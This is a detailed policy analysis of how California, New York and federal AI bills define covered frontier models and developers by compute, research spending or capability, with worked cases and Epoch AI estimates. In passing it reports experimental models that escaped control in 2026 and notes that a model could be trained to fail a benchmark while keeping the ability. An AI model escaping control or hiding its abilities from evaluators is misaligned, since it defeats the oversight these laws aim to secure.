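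The best argument for the lower threshold is that training methods have improved. SB 1047's equivalent-capability clause would have covered any model that performed like a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A California law passed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, four years after the start of 2024. If efficiency doubled every year, methods would be 16 times as efficient by then, and the clause would have covered models trained with about 6 × 10^24 operations. If efficiency grew by 50% a year, methods would be about five times as efficient, and the clause would have covered models trained with about 2 × 10^25 operations. AB 1's threshold lies between these two figures, so it would restore roughly the coverage that California gave up in June 2024, without requiring anyone to forecast a benchmark score. Unlike the clause's coverage, the threshold would then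 stay fixed until lawmakers changed it.

The lower compute line would also narrow the gap in SB 53 that lets a large developer leave a dangerous distilled model out of its safety framework. A model distilled using 5 × 10^25 operations would become a frontier model, but one distilled using 5 × 10^24 would still fall below the threshold if the law counted only the distilled model's own training.

The new threshold would match the European Union's, so developers would not have to track two figures. But a threshold alone would not give California the European regulator's power to cover smaller models based on other evidence.

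The objection is that 10^25 operations is no longer a large amount of compute. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, raised it in October against a federal draft that had the same threshold and that he said Anthropic had written. He asked whether 10^25 was "still the frontier" and predicted that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

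He is right about the frontier. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the rate California's working group cited, leading models would go from about 10^25 operations in June 2024 to about 1.3 × 10^27 by the start of 2028. A model at AB 1's threshold would use less than 1% of that. Such a model would also be cheap, since its compute would cost $10 million at Foley & Lardner's 2024 price and compute prices tend to fall.

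"Most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration, though. Most start-ups that sell AI products build them on another company's model and will never train one with 10^25 operations. Those that train one would be in AB 1's lower tier unless they also spent more than $100 million a year on research. The burden on them would depend on what the bill's risk assessment ends up requiring. A developer with a $10 million training budget could reasonably run a few standard tests for dangerous abilities, but would struggle to match the months of expert testing that a leading laboratory can pay for.

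Mowshowitz expects critics to say that rules of this kind protect the leading laboratories from competition. He replies that AB 1 puts its meaningful restrictions only on those laboratories, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be at a disadvantage. His reply is good for the upper tier but weaker for the lower one, where a small company would take on duties that a rival with a model just below 10^25 operations would not have.

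### Spending in place of revenue

Bauer-Kahan's reason for the spending test is that companies spending more than $100 million a year "have the resources to meet" the strongest requirements. This argument concerns what companies can afford, not how dangerous their models are. But it supports a spending test better than a revenue test, because a company that spends $100 million a year on frontier research can evidently pay for a compliance team, even if it has no customers.

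A laboratory that has raised $3 billion and spends $400 million a year on research may not have sold anything yet. If such a laboratory trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, SB 53 treats it as a small frontier developer with only basic duties, while AB 1 would put it in the upper tier.

The change would also remove some companies from the upper tier. For example, a retailer with $10 billion in revenue that trains one very large model and spends $60 million a year on such work is a large frontier developer under SB 53 but would not be under AB 1. This would partly address the working group's objection to general measures of company size.

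A research spending test also suits the incidents of 2026 better than a revenue test. The models that escaped were experimental versions being tested, so the danger came from research rather than sales. A laboratory that runs many experiments has more opportunities to lose control of a model, whatever its revenue. Bauer-Kahan does not make this argument in her summary, but it is stronger than the affordability argument for a bill that would put evaluators inside laboratories.

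New York's original RAISE Act also counted spending, but it would not have covered a company that trained three models from scratch for $40 million each. At 4 × 10^25 operations each, all three would be frontier models under AB 1. If the company trained them within a year, the $120 million spent on computing would make it a large frontier developer. If it trained them over three years, its status would depend on what else it spent on research.

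An earlier California proposal, a ballot measure called the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, also counted research spending. It required a company to meet at least two of several tests of scale, including research spending of $500 million a year, a valuation above $10 billion, and more than $1 billion raised for AI development. Requiring two tests makes it less useful for a company to manipulate one figure. AB 1 relies on one test of scale, research spending, and sets the threshold at a fifth of the ballot measure's figure.

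That figure is harder for outsiders to check than revenue. A listed company publishes its total research and development costs but usually not the share that goes to frontier AI, and a private company may publish neither. The figure also depends heavily on which costs count, because engineers may divide their time between a new model and the product that uses it, and the same chips may both serve customers and run experiments. A company with $110 million of relevant costs would have a reason to classify $15 million of them as product development. The state's embedded evaluators could spot this, but they would be there only if the company had already counted itself as large.

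AB 1 uses the $100 million threshold that Bauer-Kahan's committee first proposed for SB 53's revenue test, but applies it to spending instead of revenue. Fast-growing AI companies often spend more than they earn, and for those that do, the new test is much stricter than a revenue test at the same amount.

### How SB 27 selects companies and what it would limit

On the same day, Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which goes much further than AB 1. It would cap the share of a company's computing power used for recursive self-improvement. According to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026), Becker fears "explosive growth in capabilities" that humans could not control. Lawmakers introduced more than a dozen AI bills that day, including one for a moratorium.

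Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* describes SB 27 as covering large frontier developers. SB 53 defines that group by compute and revenue, and AB 1 would redefine it by compute and research spending. Becker said SB 27 would apply to the five laboratories "moving fastest", which sounds like a capability-based trigger, but he did not name them, Focal News reports. Under either definition, SB 27 would cover any company that passed the thresholds, however slowly its models were improving, so the number need not stay at five.

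Covered companies would publish monthly reports showing how they divide their computing power between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would check the reports. A company would also have to spend a minimum amount on safety and security, and wait before using a new model internally for AI research. The Office of Emergency Services would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter.

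A cap on the share of computing used for self-improvement lets the permitted amount grow with a company's total computing. If the limit is 20%, a company that uses 10^27 operations a month could put 2 × 10^26 of them into self-improvement. If it doubled its computing to serve more customers, it could double its self-improvement work and still comply. A laboratory with few customers might do the same 2 × 10^26 operations of research out of a total of 4 × 10^26. Its share would be 50%, so it would have to cut back. The cap would therefore most restrict companies that mainly do research, and it would slow a growing company only if the office kept lowering the percentage. The pseudonymous commentator Roon, whom Mowshowitz quotes as favorable to AB 1, has mixed feelings about SB 27 partly because of these fractional caps.

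Capability may matter for the limits the state sets on covered companies. Mowshowitz reads SB 27 as allowing speed limits on progress and possibly "absolute limits on capability advancement". To enforce such a limit, the office would need to measure how much more capable a new model is than the last, which raises the same questions about benchmarks as SB 1047's equivalent-capability clause did. Here the measurement would determine how far a covered company may go, rather than whether the law covers it. An office that reviewed its limits every quarter could also replace a benchmark that was no longer useful more easily than a legislature could.

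Mowshowitz endorses the bill but writes that he would not have done so a year earlier, because he would have worried about poor or overly aggressive implementation. He now thinks AI systems may be less than a year from recursive self-improvement, and that the risk of a badly run cap is worth taking. That case depends heavily on his timeline, because if self-improvement is further off, the state has time to learn from the monthly reports before it limits anything.

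### Federal drafts and preemption

Congress could make both bills irrelevant through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), the act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as SB 53 does, and sets tiers by developer size. The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside verifiers. The Commerce Department could adjust the thresholds by regulation, which no California agency can do under SB 53.

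An earlier House draft from the pair would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording would probably have blocked AB 1 and SB 27 and suspended the frontier laws that California, New York and Illinois have already enacted. It is less clear how much state law the FRONTIER Act would displace. State attorneys general could choose to receive its incident reports, but states could still lose the power to require anything more.

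The thresholds determine which models would lose coverage if federal law preempted California's. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be a frontier model under AB 1 but not under the FRONTIER Act. If federal law overrode California's, neither would cover it. If federal law set only a minimum, California could still regulate that model, and the largest models would face both sets of rules. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt the state's framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling", Newsroom America reports. The federal draft that Sacks attributes to Anthropic would leave a smaller gap because its compute threshold matches AB 1's, but its effect on state law is also unclear.

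None of these federal proposals is close to becoming law. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees and will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it is enacted first. The draft that Sacks criticized was still circulating on Capitol Hill in October. White writes in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Congress seems unable to compromise on AI rules and that state legislatures are stepping in. California's lawmakers begin work on AB 1 and SB 27 the day after the FRONTIER Act is due to lapse.

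## Which developers and models does each definition catch or miss?

A company often meets some of the six main definitions in the California and New York bills but not others. Five invented cases cover most of these differences. In all of them, compute costs $80 million per 10^26 operations, a little less than Foley & Lardner's 2024 estimate of $100 million, and each training run fits within one calendar year.

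- A start-up with $30 million in annual revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of $160 million.
- A small laboratory matches the best current models with only 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of $24 million.
- A conglomerate with $20 billion in annual revenue trains a model well behind the leaders with 8 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of $64 million.
- An AI company that has spent $150 million training one frontier model distills it into a smaller model that is nearly as good, at a cost of $8 million.
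- A company trains a model with slightly more than 10^26 operations for $80 million.

| Definition | Start-up, 2 × 10^26 | Efficient laboratory, 3 × 10^25 | Conglomerate, 8 × 10^25 | $8 million distillation | 10^26 run for $80 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as introduced | Covered | Covered | Unclear | Probably covered | Covered |
| SB 1047 as passed | Covered | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
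| SB 53 | Basic duties | Missed | Missed | Missed | Covered, tier depends on revenue |
| RAISE Act as passed | Covered | Missed | Missed | Covered | Missed |
| RAISE Act as amended | Basic duties | Missed | Missed | Missed | Covered, tier depends on revenue |
| AB 1 as introduced | Fuller duties | Covered, tier depends on research spending | Covered, tier depends on research spending | On the threshold | Covered, probably with fuller duties |

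The first row treats the words "in 2024" in SB 1047's original compute test as a drafting mistake. The last row is based on Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's summary and Mowshowitz's reading of the bill. Lawmakers may still change both thresholds.

All six definitions cover the start-up, but the two enacted laws, SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, require the least of it. Its low revenue puts it in their lower tier, whereas SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have given it the same duties as Google. AB 1 would move it to the upper tier because the training run alone costs more than $100 million. If compute prices had fallen by another two-fifths, the same run would have cost $96 million, and SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would not have covered the start-up.

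Only two definitions cover the efficient laboratory: SB 1047 as introduced, because of how well the laboratory's model performs, and AB 1, because 3 × 10^25 operations is above the new threshold. If the laboratory did the same work with 9 × 10^24 operations, AB 1 would miss it too.

The conglomerate's $20 billion in revenue makes no difference under SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act, because revenue matters only once a developer has passed the compute test. It is unclear whether SB 1047's first version would cover the conglomerate's model, because the bill did not fix the standard of comparison. The model is well behind today's leaders but would easily match a good model from 2024. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* mentions critics who worry that companies will deliberately stay just below 10^26 operations. The conglomerate could do so without giving up much, since it can use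 another 2 × 10^25 operations before it reaches the threshold.

The original RAISE Act is the only one of the six that clearly covers the $8 million distillation, because it had a rule for distilled models. Under SB 53, the company has duties because of its larger model but can leave the smaller one out of its safety framework. The distillation falls just short of AB 1's threshold at the assumed price, because $8 million buys exactly 10^25 operations and the bill covers only models that used more than that.

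The definitions without a cost floor catch the $80 million run. SB 1047 as passed and the original RAISE Act miss it because it cost less than their floor, although its compute is above their threshold. Under AB 1, the company would need to spend only another $20 million or so on staff and experiments that year to reach the upper tier.

### How many real models exceed each threshold

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so counts of models above a threshold rely on estimates. Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers that were trained with at least 10^25 operations by mid-2025. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19, and the other 14 came from Meta, Mistral, xAI, ByteDance, Huawei, Nvidia, Inflection, the Chinese developer Z.ai and the Saudi oil company Aramco.

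Aramco is a real example of the conglomerate case. Epoch puts its model at 1.1 × 10^25 operations, which is just above AB 1's threshold and about a ninth of SB 53's. (Whether California could apply its law to Aramco is a separate question.)

The estimates vary a lot in quality. If a developer has disclosed a model's size and the amount of training data, the calculation is simple, because training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so training it took roughly 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 operations. For other models, Epoch estimates compute from the number of chips and the length of the run, or from what the developer has revealed about cost.

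When Epoch has none of this information, it estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute it knows. Epoch tested this method on several models by withholding their true compute figures, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, which is above AB 1's threshold, while the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it.

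An error of that size matters because many models are close to one of the thresholds. Epoch could not rule out that another 22 models had used 10^25 operations. It estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 operations, a range that covers almost all of the gap between AB 1's threshold and SB 53's.

Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26 operations. xAI's Grok-3 is at 4.6 × 10^26, an estimate Epoch considers fairly precise. Claude Opus 4 is at 1.5 × 10^26, which Epoch labels speculative, with a likely range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Epoch gives no figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are reasoning models, which score higher partly because they use more compute while answering, so their scores are a poor guide to how much compute their training used.

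There are projections for late 2026 but no comparable count. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) is evidently the source of the figures Crowell & Moring cite, about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Epoch first projected the size of each year's largest training run from trends in investment, chip prices and training time. It then assumed that the sizes of other training runs, relative to the largest, would be distributed much as they had been since 2010.

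The projected number of models above 10^26 operations depends heavily on investment. For the start of 2027, Epoch's cautious scenario gives about 10 models and its aggressive one about 80. For 2030, the range is 61 to 528, with a middle figure of 235. In the middle scenario, only 11 of the models released in 2030 use more than a tenth as much compute as that year's largest, so most models above 10^26 operations would by then be far from the frontier.

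These figures probably understate how many models SB 53 covers. Epoch counted only notable models and counted all versions a developer built on one original training run as a single model. SB 53 requires a new report for each substantially modified frontier model, so one original training run could lead to several reports.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the lower threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, probably AB 1's first year in force. If developers kept making an average of 2.75 such models each, as in Epoch's list, that would imply roughly 40 to 110 developers. This calculation is crude because the leading companies may release models faster than newcomers appear, or the reverse.

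The largest training runs have also become harder to identify. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It still lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. On that trend, the largest run of December 2026 should be nearly ten times as large as Grok 4's. Developers may be keeping such runs secret. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggests that they may also be using compute differently. It reports that the big companies use a great deal of compute on experiments to find better training methods, and that Grok 4 was not considered markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

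The leading companies can easily afford a training run that passes SB 53's compute threshold. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At $80 million per 10^26 operations, less than 1% of that quarter's spending would pay for such a run. The uncertainty about compute therefore matters most for smaller developers, whose largest models may be on either side of the threshold.

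### Did any model meet SB 53's threshold when it passed?

xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed SB 53, and Epoch estimates that its training compute was more than four times the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. Grok 4 followed in July. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also reports that analysts thought a few models were above the threshold. Brookings's explainer on SB 53 is therefore wrong to say that "no current foundation models meet this threshold" and that the threshold is "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs.

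The claim about orders of magnitude is even less accurate. If it were true, the leading models of 2025 would have taken 10^24 operations or less to train, but Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 in 2023. A milder version of the claim was accurate in the summer of 2024, when Foley & Lardner knew of no model above the threshold.

Brookings also estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. That could be true even if no finished model had passed the compute threshold, because SB 53 also covers developers that have started training such a model. But Brookings describes companies with over $500 million in revenue as covered "in addition to" frontier models, when revenue matters only for companies that already meet the compute threshold. Epoch's figures firmly support only one developer having met it by September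 2025, xAI, which Brookings does not name. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic very probably had too, given their resources, but outsiders could not show this from published information.

### How quickly a fixed threshold loses models

The working group pointed out that a fixed threshold can miss capable models as training methods become more efficient. Estimates of how quickly efficiency improves differ by about a factor of two. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* puts the doubling time at 16 months. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute a language model needs for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months.

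If efficiency doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months a developer can match a model that originally took 10^26 operations by using

10^26 ÷ 2^(*t*/*d*) operations.

The table applies this formula to a model that used exactly 10^26 operations in September 2025, when SB 53 became law.

| Time since September 2025 | Compute needed if efficiency doubles every 16 months | Compute needed if it doubles every 8 months |
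|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.9 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 3 years | 2.1 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| 4 years | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^24 |

By January 2028, when AB 1 would normally take effect, matching the level of performance that SB 53 covered when Newsom signed it would take about 3.1 × 10^25 operations at the slower rate and 9.6 × 10^24 at the faster one. At the faster rate, AB 1's tenfold cut, to 10^25 operations, would come just too late to restore coverage at that level. At the slower rate, AB 1 would cover models somewhat weaker than that, and would continue to do so for about two more years.

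The further a model's training compute is above the threshold, the longer it takes before developers can match that model with compute below the threshold. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 operations, so efficiency has to improve fivefold before a developer can match it with less than 10^26. That takes about 19 months at the faster rate, until early 2027, or 37 months at the slower rate, until the summer of 2028. But a developer may already have done it, because xAI seems to have got less out of its compute than its rivals did. Claude Opus 4 was about as good as Grok 4, and the lower half of Epoch's range for its training compute is mostly below 10^26.

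These rates are averages over many models and tasks, and a developer can't count on them in any particular year. New methods may help more with programming than with biology, and some work well only in very large models. Still, even at the slower rate, a model of a given capability could fall from SB 53's threshold to AB 1's in about four and a half years.

### DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.3

DeepSeek's V2 model, from 2024, used 10^24 operations in training, 1% of SB 53's threshold. When Epoch AI tried to estimate V2's compute from its benchmark scores, it got 4.6 × 10^24. Some of that gap is ordinary error, but it also suggests that V2 performed like a typical efficient model trained with several times as much compute.

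V3 followed in December 2024. DeepSeek reported that training it took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. At 1.44 × 10^18 useful operations per GPU-hour, the rate used earlier to calculate SB 1047's cost floor, training took about 4 × 10^24 operations, or 4% of SB 53's threshold and 40% of AB 1's. At $2 per GPU-hour, it cost less than $6 million, excluding earlier experiments.

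A month later, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into R1, a reasoning model with open weights that anyone could download and run. Epoch AI (2026) describes R1 as closing the gap with American frontier models that were only months old. SB 53 counts compute used for reinforcement learning, but R1 would have reached the threshold of 10^26 operations only if that stage had used 24 times as much compute as V3's original training.

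Of the six definitions, only SB 1047 as introduced could have covered R1, because only that one considered performance directly. Even then, DeepSeek could have argued that R1's performance was close to that of the best models but not quite similar. R1's training compute was about half of even AB 1's lower threshold, unless the reinforcement learning used unexpectedly large amounts of compute. The original RAISE Act's distillation rule would have made little difference, because even if DeepSeek had made V3 by distilling an American frontier model, a $6 million model would have left the company far below $100 million in total spending.

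The most relevant open-weight model for 2026 is Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In October, Epoch AI ranked it first among open-weight models on an index that combines several tests of computer security skills. Its score matched those of the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. Cyberattacks are among the harms these laws are meant to prevent, so this lag is a useful measure of how soon an ability that first appears in a covered company's model may become freely available.

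Epoch's comparison doesn't include GLM-5.3's training compute, and the model's lag of six or seven months behind closed models isn't enough to determine which definitions cover it. At the faster rate of progress, efficiency improves by a factor of about 1.8 in that time. If Z.ai made only average progress, it needed more than half as much compute as the closed models it caught up with, and GLM-5.3's training compute might well be above 10^26 operations. If Z.ai did as well as DeepSeek, the total could be below 10^25. Anyone can download the weights and test what the model can do, but five of the six definitions depend on a number that the developer hasn't made public.

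### What counts as training compute

Even a developer with complete records can have trouble deciding how much compute to report. The enacted laws count reinforcement learning, but that stage includes two kinds of work. The model generates many attempts at each problem, and the developer then adjusts the weights to make the high-scoring attempts more likely. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, while training on one takes about six.

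Suppose the conglomerate with the 8 × 10^25 model adds 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from one attempt in eight. For every eight tokens the model writes, writing takes 16 operations per parameter and learning takes six. Writing the attempts therefore takes about 2.2 × 10^25 operations, and learning takes about 0.8 × 10^25. If the company counts only the learning, its total is 8.8 × 10^25 and SB 53 does not apply. If it counts both, its total is 1.1 × 10^26, SB 53 applies, and the company's revenue makes it a large frontier developer, subject to all of the law's duties.

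The more natural reading is that both count, since the attempts' only purpose is to train the model. But SB 53 gives no method for the calculation, and a company in this position would have reason to prefer the lower figure.

Synthetic data, which is training material that another model wrote, raises the working group's question of how much of the larger model's compute to count. The company that made the $8 million distillation used 10^25 operations to train its smaller model. Suppose the larger model uses 200 billion parameters for each token and first wrote five trillion tokens of training text. Writing that text would have taken another 2 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 2 × 10^24 operations. Training the larger model took about 1.9 × 10^26 operations, the amount $150 million buys at the assumed price.

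| What the developer counts for the distilled model | Total | Over AB 1's threshold? | Over SB 53's threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the smaller model | 1.0 × 10^25 | No, exactly on it | No |
| The same, plus writing the data | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| The same, plus training the larger model | 2.0 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The last method would make almost any model that learns from a frontier model's output a frontier model itself, including a student's weekend project. The method that counts only the smaller model's training ignores the compute used to generate its training text, even when the developer generated that text only to train the smaller model. Counting both is a sensible compromise, but it is unclear how to count the text if the company uses it to train ten models. The company could count the full 2 × 10^24 operations toward each model or a tenth toward each. Another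 company that downloads the text may not know how much compute was used to generate it.

Experiments are easier to classify but may matter more. A developer may run hundreds of small trials to find a good training method and then use it in one efficient final run. On the most natural reading, SB 53 excludes these trials, as the original RAISE Act did, because it counts the compute used to train the model. If laboratories are moving compute from their largest runs into experiments, as Transformer's report suggests, a test of training compute will cover less and less of their work. AB 1's spending test should count those experiments as research, but only after a developer has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^25 operations.

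None of the six definitions counts the compute a model uses to answer a question, so none accounts for inference scaling. The conglomerate's model might solve problems with an hour of computing that it could not solve in a minute, but its training total would still be 8 × 10^25.

Lawmakers could not easily add the compute used to run a model to the total, because it depends on customers as well as the developer. The figure would be higher for a company that leaves the model running all night than for a user who wants a quick answer, and the developer could not know the total before release. Yet this use of compute is growing quickly. Epoch AI reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing capacity of chips grew 2.6-fold.

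Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how much compute five leading developers use for research, for training and for answering users. These may give outsiders a better idea of how companies divide their compute, but they are totals for whole companies, and applying the laws requires a figure for each model. The categories also overlap. If a developer later trains a new version of a model on answers the model gave to customers, the compute used to serve those customers also produced training data.

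## Is capability a workable legal trigger, compared with compute or company size?

A capability test works best as a second step, for models that a law has already selected by compute or that a regulator has chosen to examine. It is a poor way to decide who has duties before training starts, because nobody can measure the model's capabilities yet. Developers know their compute and company size much earlier, but neither measures how dangerous a model is. How much these faults matter depends on what the law requires covered developers to do.

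### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for compute in *Training Compute Thresholds*. More training compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts its data. Models with lower loss tend to do better at useful tasks, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or it fails. These links are imperfect, and Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

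Supporters of a compute trigger defend it mainly on practical grounds. A developer has to plan and pay for the hardware in advance, the total is easy to calculate, and a cloud company can confirm it without seeing the model's design or data. Compute is also harder to fake than a benchmark score. A developer can train a model to fail a benchmark while keeping the underlying ability, but using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model.

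Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed compute threshold. She points out that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 operations over another figure, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale.

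She notes that Aya 23, a model with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. This is clearer evidence that size is a misleading guide to capability than that compute is, because training compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters. The smaller model would use as much compute as the larger one if it were trained on 22 times as much text.

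Later models support her argument better. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out. They think it unlikely that o3-mini's training used more than 10^26 operations. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below a threshold could become as powerful as those above it by using more computing when it answers. The effect has limits, because a model about as good as GPT-4 might not be able to use most of the computing if given 100,000 times the usual amount.

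Heim and Koessler recommended counting only compute from the main training run, not later fine-tuning. That seemed harmless in 2024, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates that all training after the main run took 10 to 20% of the total. California and New York count this later training, so their laws suit this change better than Heim and Koessler's proposal would. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning still typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, so even where the law counts it, it can change what a model does without moving the model over a threshold.

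The best reply to Hooker is that a filter doesn't have to measure risk. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and only then studies the ecological risk in detail. Heim and Koessler would use compute as the same kind of first check, with capability tests determining which safeguards a model needs.

A compute filter still misses dangerous models below the threshold, and specialized biology tools are the clearest case. Heim and Koessler report that these tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and that the quality of their data matters much more. A threshold low enough to catch them would cover many laboratories. These findings support Newsom's 2024 complaint about small, specialized models, though he offered no such evidence himself.

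### The case for company size

Ball, who had criticized SB 1047 from the start, and Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argue that a frontier AI law should cover large developers rather than particular models, because some of the dangers have little to do with any one model. For example, a foreign government might steal a secret training method, an employee might sabotage a laboratory's safety systems, or a company might quietly abolish the committee meant to stop it from taking risks.

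Other dangers come from combining models. For example, a developer might have a very capable agent that has no information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that does. Each might pass a safety test on its own, but someone who used them together could do serious harm.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. American law regulates drugs one product at a time, because nothing a manufacturer does later makes a drug it has already shipped more dangerous. The law mostly regulates the bank rather than its products, because a bank's failure can make a safe financial product risky overnight. The comparison is a good one, since AI developers keep changing their products after release and use their own models to build and guard new ones.

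Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. That threshold is ten times the figure in AB 1. Counting planned spending means the statute covers a fast-growing laboratory in the year it expects to pass $1 billion, rather than the year after.

The standard objection to a size test is that a well-funded laboratory with little revenue escapes it. This is a serious fault in the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all use revenue to decide which companies have the fuller duties. A spending test avoids this problem. Companies also can't easily escape a spending test by dividing the spending among subsidiaries, because courts and regulators already have ways of treating commonly controlled companies as one, and only a few companies are big enough to try.

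The sample statute still relies partly on capability, because it counts only research whose aim, or foreseeable result, is a model that can reason about as well as a typical human or better. A court would therefore have to decide what a company was trying to build. That is easier than measuring the finished model's capability, because the company will have told its investors what it was trying to build.

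A harder problem is a dangerous model from a company far behind the leaders. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that if dangerous abilities spread widely, regulating the largest developers would still be necessary but might not be enough. They suggest spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, but admit they have no "very good answer" to how the law should treat everyone else. This is a large concession, because a capability trigger is meant to catch dangerous models from small companies.

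### The case for capability

Frontier AI laws aim to prevent events such as biological attacks and cyberattacks on infrastructure. A model's ability to help someone carry out such an attack is more relevant to that aim than what the model cost or who made it. A good capability test would cover a small, efficient model that is dangerous and exempt a large one that is harmless. Lawmakers would not have to revise the test each time training methods improved, and developers could not use distillation to avoid it.

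Federal actions in 2026 show how strongly capability can influence officials. In April, Anthropic gave a restricted group access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. This prompted the White House to consider government review of the most capable models before release, for the first time under President Trump, according to CSIS. The resulting executive order, issued in June, made the review voluntary. That month the government also used export controls to block noncitizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable.

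By August, the advocacy group ARI (2026) was complaining that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Officials can evidently act on what a model can do, but it is much harder to specify the criteria in advance so that developers can plan for them.

Even a perfect capability test would not measure risk directly. A model that finds software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them, and it becomes less dangerous once software companies have repaired the flaws it can find. Heim and Koessler therefore doubt that a law should always treat a given level of capability the same way. An agency would have to revise a capability threshold as defenses improved, though probably less often than a compute threshold.

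### Advance notice

The biggest practical weakness of SB 1047's equivalent-capability clause was that it required developers to forecast benchmark scores before training. In 2024, Heim and Koessler considered such forecasts highly unreliable because forecasters disagreed widely. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure.

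Researchers have tried to avoid this problem with "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for the efficiency of the methods. SB 1047's clause did much the same in practice.

Efficiency is hard to measure. Heim and Koessler found only a few papers on the subject, and no agreement on which performance measure to use or when to apply it. Effective compute is a weak indicator of danger if the measure is loss, and it has all the faults of the benchmark if the measure is a benchmark.

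A simpler rule uses compute to trigger the duties that begin before training, and tests during training and before release to determine the rest. The developer needs to know in advance only what the law will require for each result, not what the results will be.

A model could become dangerous between two tests, so the faster models improve, the more often they have to be tested. The evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If testing every six months was enough at the earlier pace, models would now have to be tested about every three months.

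### Choosing a benchmark

A statute that names a benchmark will soon be out of date. In 2024, Heim and Koessler listed three competing benchmarks for mathematics alone. The best models now solve nearly all the school-level word problems in one of these, GSM8K. Scores also depend on small details of how the tester words the questions.

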